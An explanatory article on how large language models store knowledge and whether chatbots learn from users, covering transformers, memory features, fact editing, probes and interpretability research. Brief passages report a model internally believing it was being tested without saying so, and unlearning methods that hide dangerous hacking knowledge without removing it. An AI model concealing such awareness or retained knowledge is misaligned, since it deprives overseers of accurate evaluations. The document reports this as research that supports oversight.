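# Do large language models such as ChatGPT represent knowledge and learn from users in ways that matter for general intelligence?

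## The claim, and the parts of a chatbot it refers to

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical technology that would match or surpass people at most or all cognitive tasks. Popular accounts usually list the abilities it would need: reasoning, planning, solving puzzles, making judgements under uncertainty, communicating in ordinary language, representing knowledge (including common sense) and learning. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in late 2022, seem to represent knowledge because they answer questions on almost any subject. They also seem to learn because when a user points out a mistake, they usually give a different answer from then on. These impressions easily lead to the claim that chatbots already show some marks of general intelligence.

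Sources disagreed from the start about whether ChatGPT learns. *Is ChatGPT an AGI?* (2023), a January newsletter article from NZ Skeptics, reported the assessment of Peter Harrison, an IT professional who had conversed with ChatGPT for a couple of weeks and then checked it against Wikipedia's list of abilities. Harrison gave it full marks for language and partial credit for reasoning, and did not rate its knowledge. He wrote "Hard NO" beside learning, arguing that the network is static and does not change to take in new data. After OpenAI released its next model, GPT-4, in March 2023, the Indian magazine Down To Earth reported that a Microsoft study had found it able to reason, plan and learn from experience at or above human level. INFORMS (2023), the American society for operations research, credited ChatGPT with remembering the thread of a dialogue. A University of Sydney (2023) article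 described the chatbot's knowledge as static, but added that users could rate its answers and that OpenAI planned to use the ratings to improve it.

Much of this is disagreement about what "learn from experience" means. Harrison was asking whether the network itself changes, INFORMS was describing a single conversation, and the University of Sydney was referring to what the company would do afterwards.

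How much the answer matters depends on the definition of AGI. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition doesn't mention learning, so a system that learned nothing after its release would qualify if it did the work. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, require the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and the ability to store new information from recent experience is one of their ten equally weighted abilities. François Chollet, in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns what it starts with, plus practice, into new skills. A discovery that chatbots cannot learn would therefore not matter in itself under OpenAI's definition, would affect about a tenth of the score under that of Hendrycks and colleagues,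 and would nearly settle the question under Chollet's. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, argues that such definitions measure different quantities, so more evidence about what systems can do will not by itself make their results agree.

### How a language model is built and run

A chatbot is a product with several parts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, distinguishes the model GPT-5 from the system ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. The model at the centre is a large language model. Its one function is to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word.

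*Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) illustrates the task with an unfinished sentence, "The Earth revolves around the ...". A good model gives a high probability to "sun" and very low ones to unrelated words. In symbols, the model estimates

P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, x₂, …, xₜ),

the probability of each possible next token given all the tokens so far. To write a reply, the software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text, and so on until the reply is complete. The task sounds trivial, but to do well even on this one sentence a model needs some grammar (a noun should follow) and some astronomy. This is why a machine that only predicts text might come to hold something like knowledge.

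A neural network makes the prediction. It consists of layers of simple units, each of which combines numbers from the layer before and passes on a result. The strengths of the connections between units are the network's weights. The software first turns each token into a long list of numbers, which each layer then revises. Nearly all current language models use a design called the transformer, whose layers come in blocks. Each block has an attention layer and a multilayer perceptron, which is a plainer kind of network (*What Do Large Language Models Know?*, 2025). Attention moves information between positions in the text. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, gives the example of the word "bank", which can mean the side of a river or a financial institution. The model scores how relevant every other token is to "bank" and gives more weight to those with high scores, so a nearby "river"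 shifts the numbers for "bank" towards the riverside meaning. The perceptron then processes each position separately.

The model's context is everything it can read at that moment: the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, and any documents the software has added. The model has no other access to the conversation, so it can use a remark from ten minutes ago only if that remark is still in the context.

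The weights begin as random numbers, and pretraining makes them useful. The training software runs the model over a passage, compares its prediction with the token that came next, and adjusts all the weights slightly to make that token more probable. The usual penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the right token. If the model gave "sun" a probability of 0.5, the penalty is about 0.7; if it gave 0.01, the penalty is about 4.6 and the correction is larger. Developers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens of thousands of chips or more. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes pretraining as the key stage in which models develop their core representations of knowledge.

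In the next stage, post-training, developers train the model further on example answers, people's preferences between answers, and problems with checkable solutions, until it follows instructions and behaves like an assistant. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, the two post-training stages that Türkoğlu lists took about 65 units of computation, less than 2 per cent of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3, the model OpenAI started from. That proportion is dated, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent gains to post-training, but it suggests that most of a model's store of facts came from pretraining.

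The developer then releases the model, and in ordinary use its weights stay fixed, however many conversations it has. Two people who send identical text to the same model get identical probabilities. Harrison was right about this in 2023, but it does not settle whether chatbots learn, because the weights are only one place where a chatbot can hold information.

### Knowledge as entries, and knowledge as weights

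"Representing knowledge" had a precise meaning in artificial intelligence long before chatbots. The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s had a knowledge base, which held facts and rules that people had written down, and an inference engine, which drew conclusions from them. In a program about the history of a small town, for example, the knowledge base might contain the entry "the stone bridge opened in 1931" and the rule "a bridge stands from the year it opens until someone demolishes it". If a user asks whether the bridge was standing in 1914, the engine applies the rule to the entry and answers no. If a historian then finds that the bridge opened in 1913 and corrects that one entry, the answer becomes yes, and every other conclusion that rests on the date changes too. Anyone can read the entry and follow the steps from it to the answer.

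The weakness of this approach was that people had to write everything down, including what no adult would think worth writing. The Cyc project, which Douglas Lenat began in 1984, had large numbers of people record common-sense knowledge about time, cause and physical objects. Such programs still failed in fields their written rules did not cover.

If a language model's training text mentioned the bridge's date, the trace of it is a pattern across very many weights rather than a separate entry. The same weights help predict text about other bridges, other dates and much else, and nobody can find the fact by reading through them. This method lets a model cover many subjects without anyone entering facts by hand. Türkoğlu recounts that in 2020 GPT-3 answered 64.3 per cent of the questions in TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, with no documents to consult and no worked examples in its prompt,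 so the answers had to come from its weights.

In 1985 the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith set out the assumption behind the classical work. That assumption sets two conditions for a system to represent knowledge. The system must have internal parts that an outside observer can naturally read as statements of what it knows, and those parts must help cause the behaviour that displays the knowledge. An expert system is built to meet both conditions. Researchers can test whether a neural network meets them by trying to read a fact off its internal activity, then altering that activity and checking whether its answers change to match.

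A sceptic may reply that the weights hold knowledge of the wrong thing. In *Will ChatGPT and its successors be Artificial General Intelligence?*, the AGI researcher Pei Wang described ChatGPT in 2023 as a statistical summary of how people use language, so that "ChatGPT thinks" really means "people think". Inferring "A is C" from "A is B" and "B is C" is valid whatever the letters stand for, but ChatGPT made such inferences correctly in some cases and not in others. Wang connected the difference with the amount of relevant training text, and concluded that ChatGPT imitated reasoning but did not perform it.

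The observation was fair for the ChatGPT of early 2023, but it proves less than Wang concluded from it. People also reason better about familiar material than unfamiliar material, and few would conclude that they cannot reason. Uneven answers could come from a store of phrases or from a real but patchy model of the subject, and one cannot tell which from the answers alone.

### Three places for information, and four kinds of learning

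Besides the weights and the context, a chatbot can draw on an external store, such as a collection of documents, a database, the web, or a file of notes about the user. Software searches the store and copies what it finds into the context, where the model processes it like any other text. Türkoğlu describes an early test by Lewis and colleagues in which a system answered questions about world leaders using an index of Wikipedia. With the 2016 index, it correctly named 70 per cent of the leaders in 2016 but only 4 per cent of those in 2018. The researchers changed the answers by swapping the index, without retraining the part of the system that wrote them.

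All three look alike to a user because the answers appear in the same chat window, but the differences matter a great deal to anyone who wants to measure knowledge. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind proposal for testing AI systems against human cognitive abilities, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) point out that a test of memory for historical events becomes a test of web search once the system can go online. They still recommend testing the whole system, including its tools, because companies often do not disclose how the parts fit together and because people use the whole system. They accept the awkward consequence that a model then seems more intelligent when someone writes better software around it.

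The same division separates the different things it could mean for a chatbot to learn from a user. Suppose Maria, who lives in the town with the stone bridge, asks a chatbot when the bridge opened. The chatbot answers 1931. Maria has just seen the date carved on the parapet, and she replies that it was 1913. Four things could happen to her correction.

| What "learning" means | What changes | Who benefits | From when | For how long |
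|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapting within the conversation | The context | Maria | The next reply | Until the conversation ends or the correction drops out of the context |
| Saving a note | A store outside the model | Maria | Her next conversation | Until someone deletes the note or the software stops inserting it |
| Pooling many users' reactions for training | The weights of a later model | Possibly every user | The release of that model, perhaps months later | While that model, or a successor trained on the same data, is in service |
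| Updating the weights during use | The weights of the model in use | Everyone who shares those weights | As soon as the update is complete | Until a later update overwrites it |

Within the conversation, Maria's message becomes part of the text. When the model next has to predict a date for the bridge, attention can draw on "1913" as it drew on "river" to interpret "bank". If she asks whether the bridge was standing when the war broke out, the model may well answer yes, because the text now supports that. Researchers call this in-context learning, though some of them doubt that "learning" is the right word. Türkoğlu notes that the original GPT-3 experiments left open whether examples in a prompt teach a model an unfamiliar task or help it recognise one from its training. A simpler reason for doubt is that a model that repeats whatever the user last asserted would also have accepted 1319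 if Maria had typed that instead.

Burnell and colleagues separate learning, the acquisition of new knowledge or skill, from memory, the ability to keep it over time. If the chatbot keeps answering 1931 after the correction, it has failed to learn. If it answers 1913 all afternoon but 1931 the next morning, it has learned and then forgotten, which is expected of a model that has only its context to rely on.

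With a memory feature, the chatbot can still give Maria the 1913 date the next morning. The product saves a note that the bridge opened in 1913 and inserts it into the context of her later conversations. Only this text persists, stored in a file. The model processes the note as new text each time, and Maria's neighbour, who asks the same question from another account, still gets the answer 1931.

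Maria's correction can reach the neighbour only through something they both use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers often collect users' feedback after a release and improve the model by further fine-tuning or by connecting it to databases of recent facts. In principle, then, her correction could help people who have never heard of her. Pooled feedback reaches more people than anything else users contribute, but it is a poor way to pass on a single fact, and there is a good chance that the date will be lost. If Maria only presses the thumbs-down button, the developer learns that she disliked the reply but not what the correct date is. Training on ratings also tends to change a model's general manner. The University of Sydney article, for example, expected more feedback to make ChatGPT more likely to decline requests that had led to undesirable answers. Similarly,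 Türkoğlu reports that when Zheng and colleagues trained a model on selected conversations, its marks for conversation rose, while its score on a multiple-choice test of knowledge hardly changed.

The remaining possibility most resembles what people do. The system would immediately run a small round of training on Maria's message and store the new date in its weights, without saving a note or waiting for the next model. Harrison looked for this in ChatGPT and did not find it. As recently as March 2026, Burnell and colleagues wrote that many current systems learn only during training or in context. They added that a system would need to learn and retain new knowledge over time to behave robustly and adaptively.

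A company has good reasons to hesitate. If all users share one set of weights, Maria's neighbour benefits at once, but a prankster who insists on 1319 misleads the whole town just as quickly. A separate copy for each user would prevent that but confine the benefit to Maria. Unlike the historian's edit to the expert system, a change to one fact in the weights can also damage others, because the weights that produce the bridge's date also serve other predictions. Researchers call this problem catastrophic forgetting.

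### The kinds of evidence

Theory alone cannot yet settle how much of this a given model does. In *Beyond the Black Box*, a survey of research on how language models work, Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026) conclude that engineering is far ahead of understanding and that researchers still have to treat the models largely as black boxes. Researchers therefore rely on several kinds of evidence, and one kind often cannot answer a question that requires another.

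Researchers study stored knowledge by looking inside networks. They can train a probe, a small classifier, on a model's internal activity to find out whether a fact is readable there, which is the first of Smith's two conditions. They can also use an intervention, changing the activity or the weights and watching the output, to find out whether the model uses the fact, which is the second. In controlled training, researchers choose every sentence that a model trains on, so they know what it could have memorised and can check whether it goes beyond that.

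Mathematical theory and small purpose-built models can establish what a network with fixed weights can learn to compute within a conversation from the examples in its context. Only prompting experiments can establish whether full-size models do the same with real tasks. Company policy partly determines what happens to a correction after the conversation ends, so the evidence on that comes from documentation and from observing the products. To find out whether a system gets better with practice, researchers give it a sequence of related tasks and compare its scores with and without access to its earlier work. Experiments that update the weights after training test whether a model can learn and retain a new fact, and how much this disrupts the facts it already had.

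Experts have to decide how much a given kind of knowledge or learning should count towards general intelligence, because no experiment can settle that. But a survey of their opinions can't establish what a network does with Maria's date.

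## Stored knowledge: evidence from looking inside the network

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a network. Much of the research on stored facts concerns the multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward layer, in each transformer block. These layers hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's weights, so they are an obvious place to look for facts.

### Feed-forward layers as memories

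Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, pointed out that the formula for such a layer is almost identical to the formula for a look-up memory. Leaving out some constants, it is

FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V.

Here x is the list of numbers that represents the text so far at one position. Each row of K is a "key", and multiplying x by a key gives a single number that is larger when the two match better. The function f typically turns negative matches into zero. Each row of V is a "value", which is another list of numbers. The layer multiplies each value by the strength of its key's match and outputs the sum. A key and its value together make up one neuron. For example, a neuron's key might match phrases about a length of time that end in "a", while its value raises the probability of "while", as in "we talked for a while".

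The formula alone doesn't show that training fills this memory with anything recognisable. The researchers therefore picked 160 of the 65,536 keys at random from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. For each key, they retrieved the 25 pieces of training text that matched it best. Graduate students looked for patterns in these texts and found at least one for every key, with an average of 3.6. Keys in the lower layers mostly matched wording, such as text ending in "substitutes". From about the tenth layer upwards, more keys matched a subject. One in the top layer matched passages about television programmes that had no obvious wording in common.

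The values were harder to interpret. Geva and colleagues converted each one into a prediction of the next token and compared it with the token that followed the key's best-matching text. The two almost never agreed in the lower layers but agreed up to 3.5 per cent of the time in the upper layers, which is low but far above the 0.0004 per cent expected by chance.

A typical piece of text also activated hundreds of the 4,096 neurons in a layer. In at least 68 per cent of cases, the layer's top prediction differed from that of every one of its neurons. The memory therefore works very differently from an expert system's knowledge base, where a question about the bridge leads to one entry. A feed-forward layer blends many partial matches, and the next layer revises the result.

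### Tracing a fact and rewriting it

Recognising television programmes falls short of knowing facts such as where a building is. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, studied such facts in GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights. Given the words "The Space Needle is in downtown", the model continues with "Seattle". To find out which parts of the network this answer depends on, the researchers used causal tracing, a method that runs the model three times.

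In the first run, the model processes the sentence normally, and the software records all its internal activity. In the second, the software adds random noise to the numbers that stand for "Space Needle", which lowers the probability of "Seattle". The third run has the same noise, but the software restores the activity from the first run at one token and one layer. If "Seattle" becomes probable again, the restored activity carries information that the answer depends on. Repeating the third run for every token and layer maps where that information is.

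Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the activity only at the last token of the subject's name in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of the effect there came from the feed-forward layers. Restoring their output alone recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues proposed that when the model reaches the end of a name, its middle feed-forward layers add information stored in the weights about the subject, and attention later copies this information to the end of the sentence, where the model makes its prediction.

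If that is right, changing the weights of one such layer should change the fact. Meng and colleagues developed a method for this called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). In one test, they edited GPT-2 XL to treat the physicist Pierre Curie as if his field were medicine.

They first needed a key for Curie. They ran the model on short random texts followed by Curie's name and averaged the activity of one layer's neurons at the last token of the name. Call this average k\*. Next they needed a value. A search found a list of numbers, v\*, which made "medicine" the likely ending of "Pierre Curie's area of work is" whenever the layer produced it at that token. The search also penalised changes to how the model completed "Pierre Curie is a", so that Curie would otherwise stay much the same. Finally they changed W, the matrix that turns the layer's neuron activity into its output:

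Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*).

The difference between the output they wanted and the old weights' output is v\* − Wk\*. C summarises the keys the layer usually receives, and the researchers estimated it from Wikipedia text. Multiplying the new matrix by k\* cancels the denominator and leaves exactly v\*, so Curie's name now produces the new output. For any other key k, the output shifts by Λ multiplied by (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk. The shift is close to zero unless k resembles Curie's key in ways that most keys do not, so other names should keep nearly the same output.

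After the edit, GPT-2 XL wrote that Curie had collaborated with the physician Joseph Lister and was known for inventing the first vaccine, though neither claim was part of the edit. The model still wrongly placed the physicist Robert Millikan in astronomy. Two other editing methods caused it to describe Millikan as a medical scientist too.

Meng and colleagues then repeated the test with 7,500 false facts. The figures below are percentages of cases. "Similar subjects" are other things that the original fact is true of, such as other physicists.

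| GPT-2 XL | Prefers the new fact | Prefers it when reworded | Keeps the original fact for similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| After fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| After ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Fine-tuning also inserted the fact but damaged many neighbouring facts. ROME mostly avoided this damage, and the model still produced the new fact when the prompt was reworded, which suggests the edit did more than plant a stock phrase. A successor, MEMIT, can edit up to 10,000 facts, according to *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023).

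ROME worked best at the last token of the subject's name and in the middle layers, as the tracing had suggested, and Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that the facts are stored there. Peter Hase, Mohit Bansal and colleagues challenged that inference in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). If tracing shows where a fact is stored, then a fact traced to layer 6 should be easiest to edit at layer 6. They checked this fact by fact, mainly in the 6-billion-weight model GPT-J, and found almost no correlation between the tracing results and how well the edits worked. Some layers were better to edit than others, whatever the tracing had shown for a given fact.

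An edit to one layer can change what the model says about Curie even if the original information remains where it was. Each layer adds its output to a running total that all later layers use, so a strong enough addition at one layer can outweigh what the others contribute. Meng and colleagues had themselves conjectured that any of the middle layers could hold a given fact. Their experiments still show that a small, well-aimed change to feed-forward weights can alter one fact and much of what the model writes about it, but they don't show that the old fact was stored in a single place or that the edit erased it.

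### Reading a board, a map and a calendar

Probes, by contrast, read a network's activity without altering it. The best-known example uses the board game Othello, in which players take turns placing discs and flip any of the opponent's discs they enclose.

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li, Aspen Hopkins and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on the move lists (such as "F5, D6, C3") of 20 million randomly generated Othello games. The model never received the rules or a picture of the board, yet only about 0.01 per cent of its top predictions were illegal moves. It hadn't simply memorised games, because another copy, trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, had an error rate of only 0.02 per cent on those games.

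They then trained probes to tell from the network's activity whether each square was black, white or empty. A linear probe, which only computes weighted sums, misclassified more than 20 per cent of squares, not much better than the same kind of probe on an untrained network. A more flexible probe with a hidden layer misclassified only 1.7 per cent, compared with about 25 per cent on an untrained network.

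A more flexible probe, though, can do more of the computation itself. Given the list of moves, a sufficiently powerful classifier could work out the board without any help from Othello-GPT. Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg removed most of this worry in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). They found that earlier linear probes had failed because they were trained to detect the colour of each disc. The network instead distinguishes the discs of the player about to move from the opponent's, so it represents the same black disc differently from one turn to the next. When Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes to classify squares as "mine", "theirs" or "empty", the probes were right about more than 99 per cent of squares in the later layers. Whether a system meets Brian Cantwell Smith's requirement that an observer can naturally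 read its parts as statements therefore depends partly on the observer finding the right vocabulary.

Othello-GPT represents only a board game. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark looked for representations of the real world in Meta's Llama-2 language models. They fed the models the names of tens of thousands of places, recorded the activity at the last token of each name, and fitted linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from that activity. On names not used in the fitting, the probes for the largest model reached an R² of about 0.91, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Similar probes predicted when historical figures died, with an R² of about 0.84, and when songs, films and books came out.

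When Gurnee and Tegmark left an entire country out of the data used to fit their probes, the probes predicted locations in that country less accurately. The probes tended to put its places in roughly the right direction but not in the right position. The researchers took this to mean that the model has its own coordinates, and that a probe partly memorises how to convert them into latitude and longitude.

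Even an accurate probe cannot show that a model uses the information the probe reads. Suppose a probe reads the opening date of Maria's bridge from a model's activity. The activity might only reflect that the bridge's name is old-fashioned, and a probe fitted to thousands of bridges could guess the date fairly well from that. Or the date might be encoded in the activity but have no effect on later layers, so the model would give the same answer without it.

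Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, compare the danger to an incident in brain research. In 2009 researchers scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people in social situations, and found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. They had run so many comparisons, without correcting for the number, that some were bound to look positive by chance. Méloux and colleagues report that probes can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The Othello researchers guarded against this by also testing an untrained network.

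Researchers usually test whether a model uses the information a probe detects by changing the model's internal activity and checking whether its output changes to match. Li and colleagues altered Othello-GPT's activity until the probe's output for one disc switched to the other colour, then checked whether the model's predicted moves were the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the change. The method worked even for boards that no legal game could produce. Nanda and colleagues got similar results just by adding a multiple of the probe's direction to the activity.

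Méloux and colleagues warn that causal analyses can also give plausible results on random networks, so a visible effect from an intervention is not enough evidence by itself. The Othello result is convincing because the prediction was specific. Turning over one disc makes certain moves legal and others illegal, and random damage would be very unlikely to produce exactly those changes. The evidence for Llama-2's map is weaker because it comes mainly from probes.

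### From Dallas to Austin through Texas

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, applied the same test to a chain of reasoning. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025), Jack Lindsey, Wes Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". A model could produce that answer by first working out that the state is Texas, or simply because Dallas and Austin appeared together very often in its training text.

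The researchers trained a second network to imitate the model's feed-forward layers using millions of "features", units that are easier to label than neurons and only a few of which are active at a time. They then traced which features raised the activity of which others. The features for "Dallas" and "state" activated features for Texas. The features for "capital" activated others that made the model more likely to name a capital city, and these combined with the Texas features to make "Austin" probable. There was also a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so both explanations were partly right.

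To check whether the model used Texas to get from Dallas to Austin, the researchers switched off the Texas features and switched on California features recorded during a similar question about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". Swapping in features for Georgia produced "Atlanta", and features for the Byzantine Empire produced "Constantinople", although some swaps needed a stronger intervention than others. A memorised link between Dallas and Austin could not produce these answers, so the later part of the computation must find the capital of whatever place it is given.

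But the features belong to the second network, which only approximates Claude, and the method didn't explain how attention selected the information it moved from one position to another. The researchers got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The Dallas example shows that a large language model can combine two stored facts in this way, but not how often it does.

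Newer tools make such intermediate steps easier to find. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe improvements to the Jacobian lens, an Anthropic method for reading the concepts a model represents at its middle layers. In their tests, the new version more reliably found reasoning steps that the model did not state, though they present the work as preliminary.

### Single neurons after all?

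The Dallas study used learned features because most researchers had given up on interpreting individual neurons. Anthropic (2023) had argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. For example, one neuron in the image-recognition model Inception v1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that when a network has more concepts than neurons, unrelated concepts have to share neurons.

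Evidence against this view had been building for some time. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that the memories Geva and colleagues had described are nearly as interpretable as the features extracted by sparse autoencoders, the standard tool for learning features. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that tracing a computation through neurons takes no more units than tracing it through such features.

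Nick Cammarata's long essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* brought the argument to a wider audience in October 2026. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped to find the original evidence for superposition and now thinks that researchers, himself included, misread it. The cat-and-car neuron, for instance, seems to respond to a V shape that cats and cars have in common. From preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons have one main job, if positive and negative activity count separately. He warns that this figure depends on what counts as one job and on how much weak activity to include. He argues that most of the apparent muddle arises because neurons come to respond to related inputs during training. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself" as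 well.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from Goodfire, reports tests that depend less on such judgements. The tests used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token to a few of its many groups of neurons, known as experts. Silencing the weakest 92.2 per cent of the neuron activity in those experts raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. Given a short written description of a neuron, another model could tell passages that activate that neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy, though random text is an easy comparison. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

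In reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured 23 open models by the same 2.9 per cent standard. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest model has far more neurons, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if every neuron had a clear label, nobody could read 286,000 labels to find out why a model chose one word.

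Of these studies, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellows programme, is the most relevant to stored facts. It examines both what activates each neuron and what the neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for a question about a password-cracking tool and for a question about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The link between these otherwise unrelated questions is that the neuron adds "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

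Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. A fact can therefore be spread across many neurons and still be readable. This fits what Hase and colleagues found. If many neurons contribute to the answer "Seattle", no single layer needs to hold it, and an edit can succeed in several places.

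The same results make it harder to tell when a model has lost a fact, because a model that no longer gives an answer may still contain the knowledge needed to produce it. Some developers train models to "unlearn" dangerous knowledge. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested several such methods on knowledge about hacking, and most of them appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it.

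Researchers disagree about how far this work goes towards explaining a whole model. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two sceptics' reactions to Cammarata's essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of how the best models work.

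*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported in December that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from trying to break models down completely into understandable parts, which had proved difficult, and towards work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Lindsey's reasons include the need to investigate misbehaviour by Claude and other systems now, so the change doesn't show that a complete account is impossible. But for now, researchers can follow particular facts through a model but cannot list all the knowledge it contains.

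### Whether any of this is belief

Philosophers usually take knowledge to involve belief, and researchers increasingly describe models as having beliefs. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes cases where Claude "believed, but did not say" that someone was testing it. The researchers' tool uses two copies of a model. One turns internal activity into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't directly require the description to be true, so the researchers checked their main cases by other methods.

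In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein propose four conditions, all matters of degree, for calling a model's internal state a belief. The state should be accurate on subjects where one would expect the model to be right. It should be coherent, so that a model that represents a sentence as true represents its negation as false. It should be uniform, meaning that the model represents truth in the same way across subjects such as chemistry and geography. Finally, the model should use the state to produce its output.

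The representations found inside these models are largely accurate. Probes recover almost all of the Othello board from Othello-GPT and a good approximation of the world map from Llama-2. Interventions also show that some models use these representations. Changing a disc in Othello-GPT's internal board changes the legal moves it predicts, and replacing Texas with California inside Claude changes the capital it names. It is more of an assumption that Llama-2 uses its map.

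Uniformity is much less certain. The studies of the board, the map and the Texas features examined representations of particular things. None looked for a common mark that separates what a model represents as true from what it merely represents. A model can represent Atlantis, for example, without representing it as real. Other researchers have looked for such a mark by training probes on true and false sentences. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes which did well on plain statements often failed when the statements contained "not". These probes were probably detecting something that usually accompanied truth in their training sentences rather than truth itself.

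That failure is also evidence against coherence, though the evidence on coherence is mixed. In Othello-GPT's board, changing one square has the right consequences for the others. When Curie's profession was edited in GPT-2 XL, the model's text about his colleagues and discoveries changed to match. But Meng and colleagues found that the associations they edited run in only one direction. The model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits. The expert system's knowledge base would have needed only one entry for both.

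## Stored knowledge: evidence from controlled training and testing

Examining a trained network can reveal what knowledge it contains, but not which text it learned that knowledge from. If a chatbot names Abraham Lincoln's birthplace, it may have learned the fact from a biography or from the same question and its answer in the training data. To distinguish these cases, researchers write text about people who don't exist and train a model on it, so they know every sentence the model was trained on, how often it appeared and how it was worded. If the model then answers a question that wasn't in its training text, the answer must come from what it learned from those sentences.

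### Stored but out of reach

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people. Each had a random date and city of birth, university, subject and employer, and a place of work determined by the employer. A program turned these details into six-sentence biographies. The researchers trained small transformers from scratch on the biographies alone, then fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half of the people. They then tested the models with the same kinds of question about the other half. Fine-tuning had taught the models how to answer such questions, but they could have learned these particular answers only from the biographies.

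When each person had a single biography, with the facts always in the same order, the model could recite the text almost perfectly but answered only 9.7 per cent of the questions correctly. A model more than five times larger, trained on each biography 1,350 times, also failed. But when each person had five biographies that differed in wording and sentence order, the score rose to 96.6 per cent.

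Probes suggested why. In the model that had seen one version of each biography, a probe could identify a person's employer only about 2 per cent of the time until the word just before the employer's name, when it was almost always right. The model had linked the employer to all the preceding details together, roughly as "whoever was born on this date, grew up in this city and studied this subject works here". A question that gives only the person's name includes none of those details. In the model trained on varied biographies, the probe could read all six facts as soon as the name was complete.

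Real training text lies between these extremes, because the internet describes famous people in many ways and obscure people in few. Allen-Zhu and Li found that varied biographies of some people also improved answers about people with only one, so a model seems to learn a general way of storing facts by name. Mixing questions into the original training raised the score to 86.6 per cent even when each person had only one biography. But if only one local web page mentions the date of Maria's bridge, a model might finish that page's sentence and still be unable to answer her question.

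### How much a model can hold

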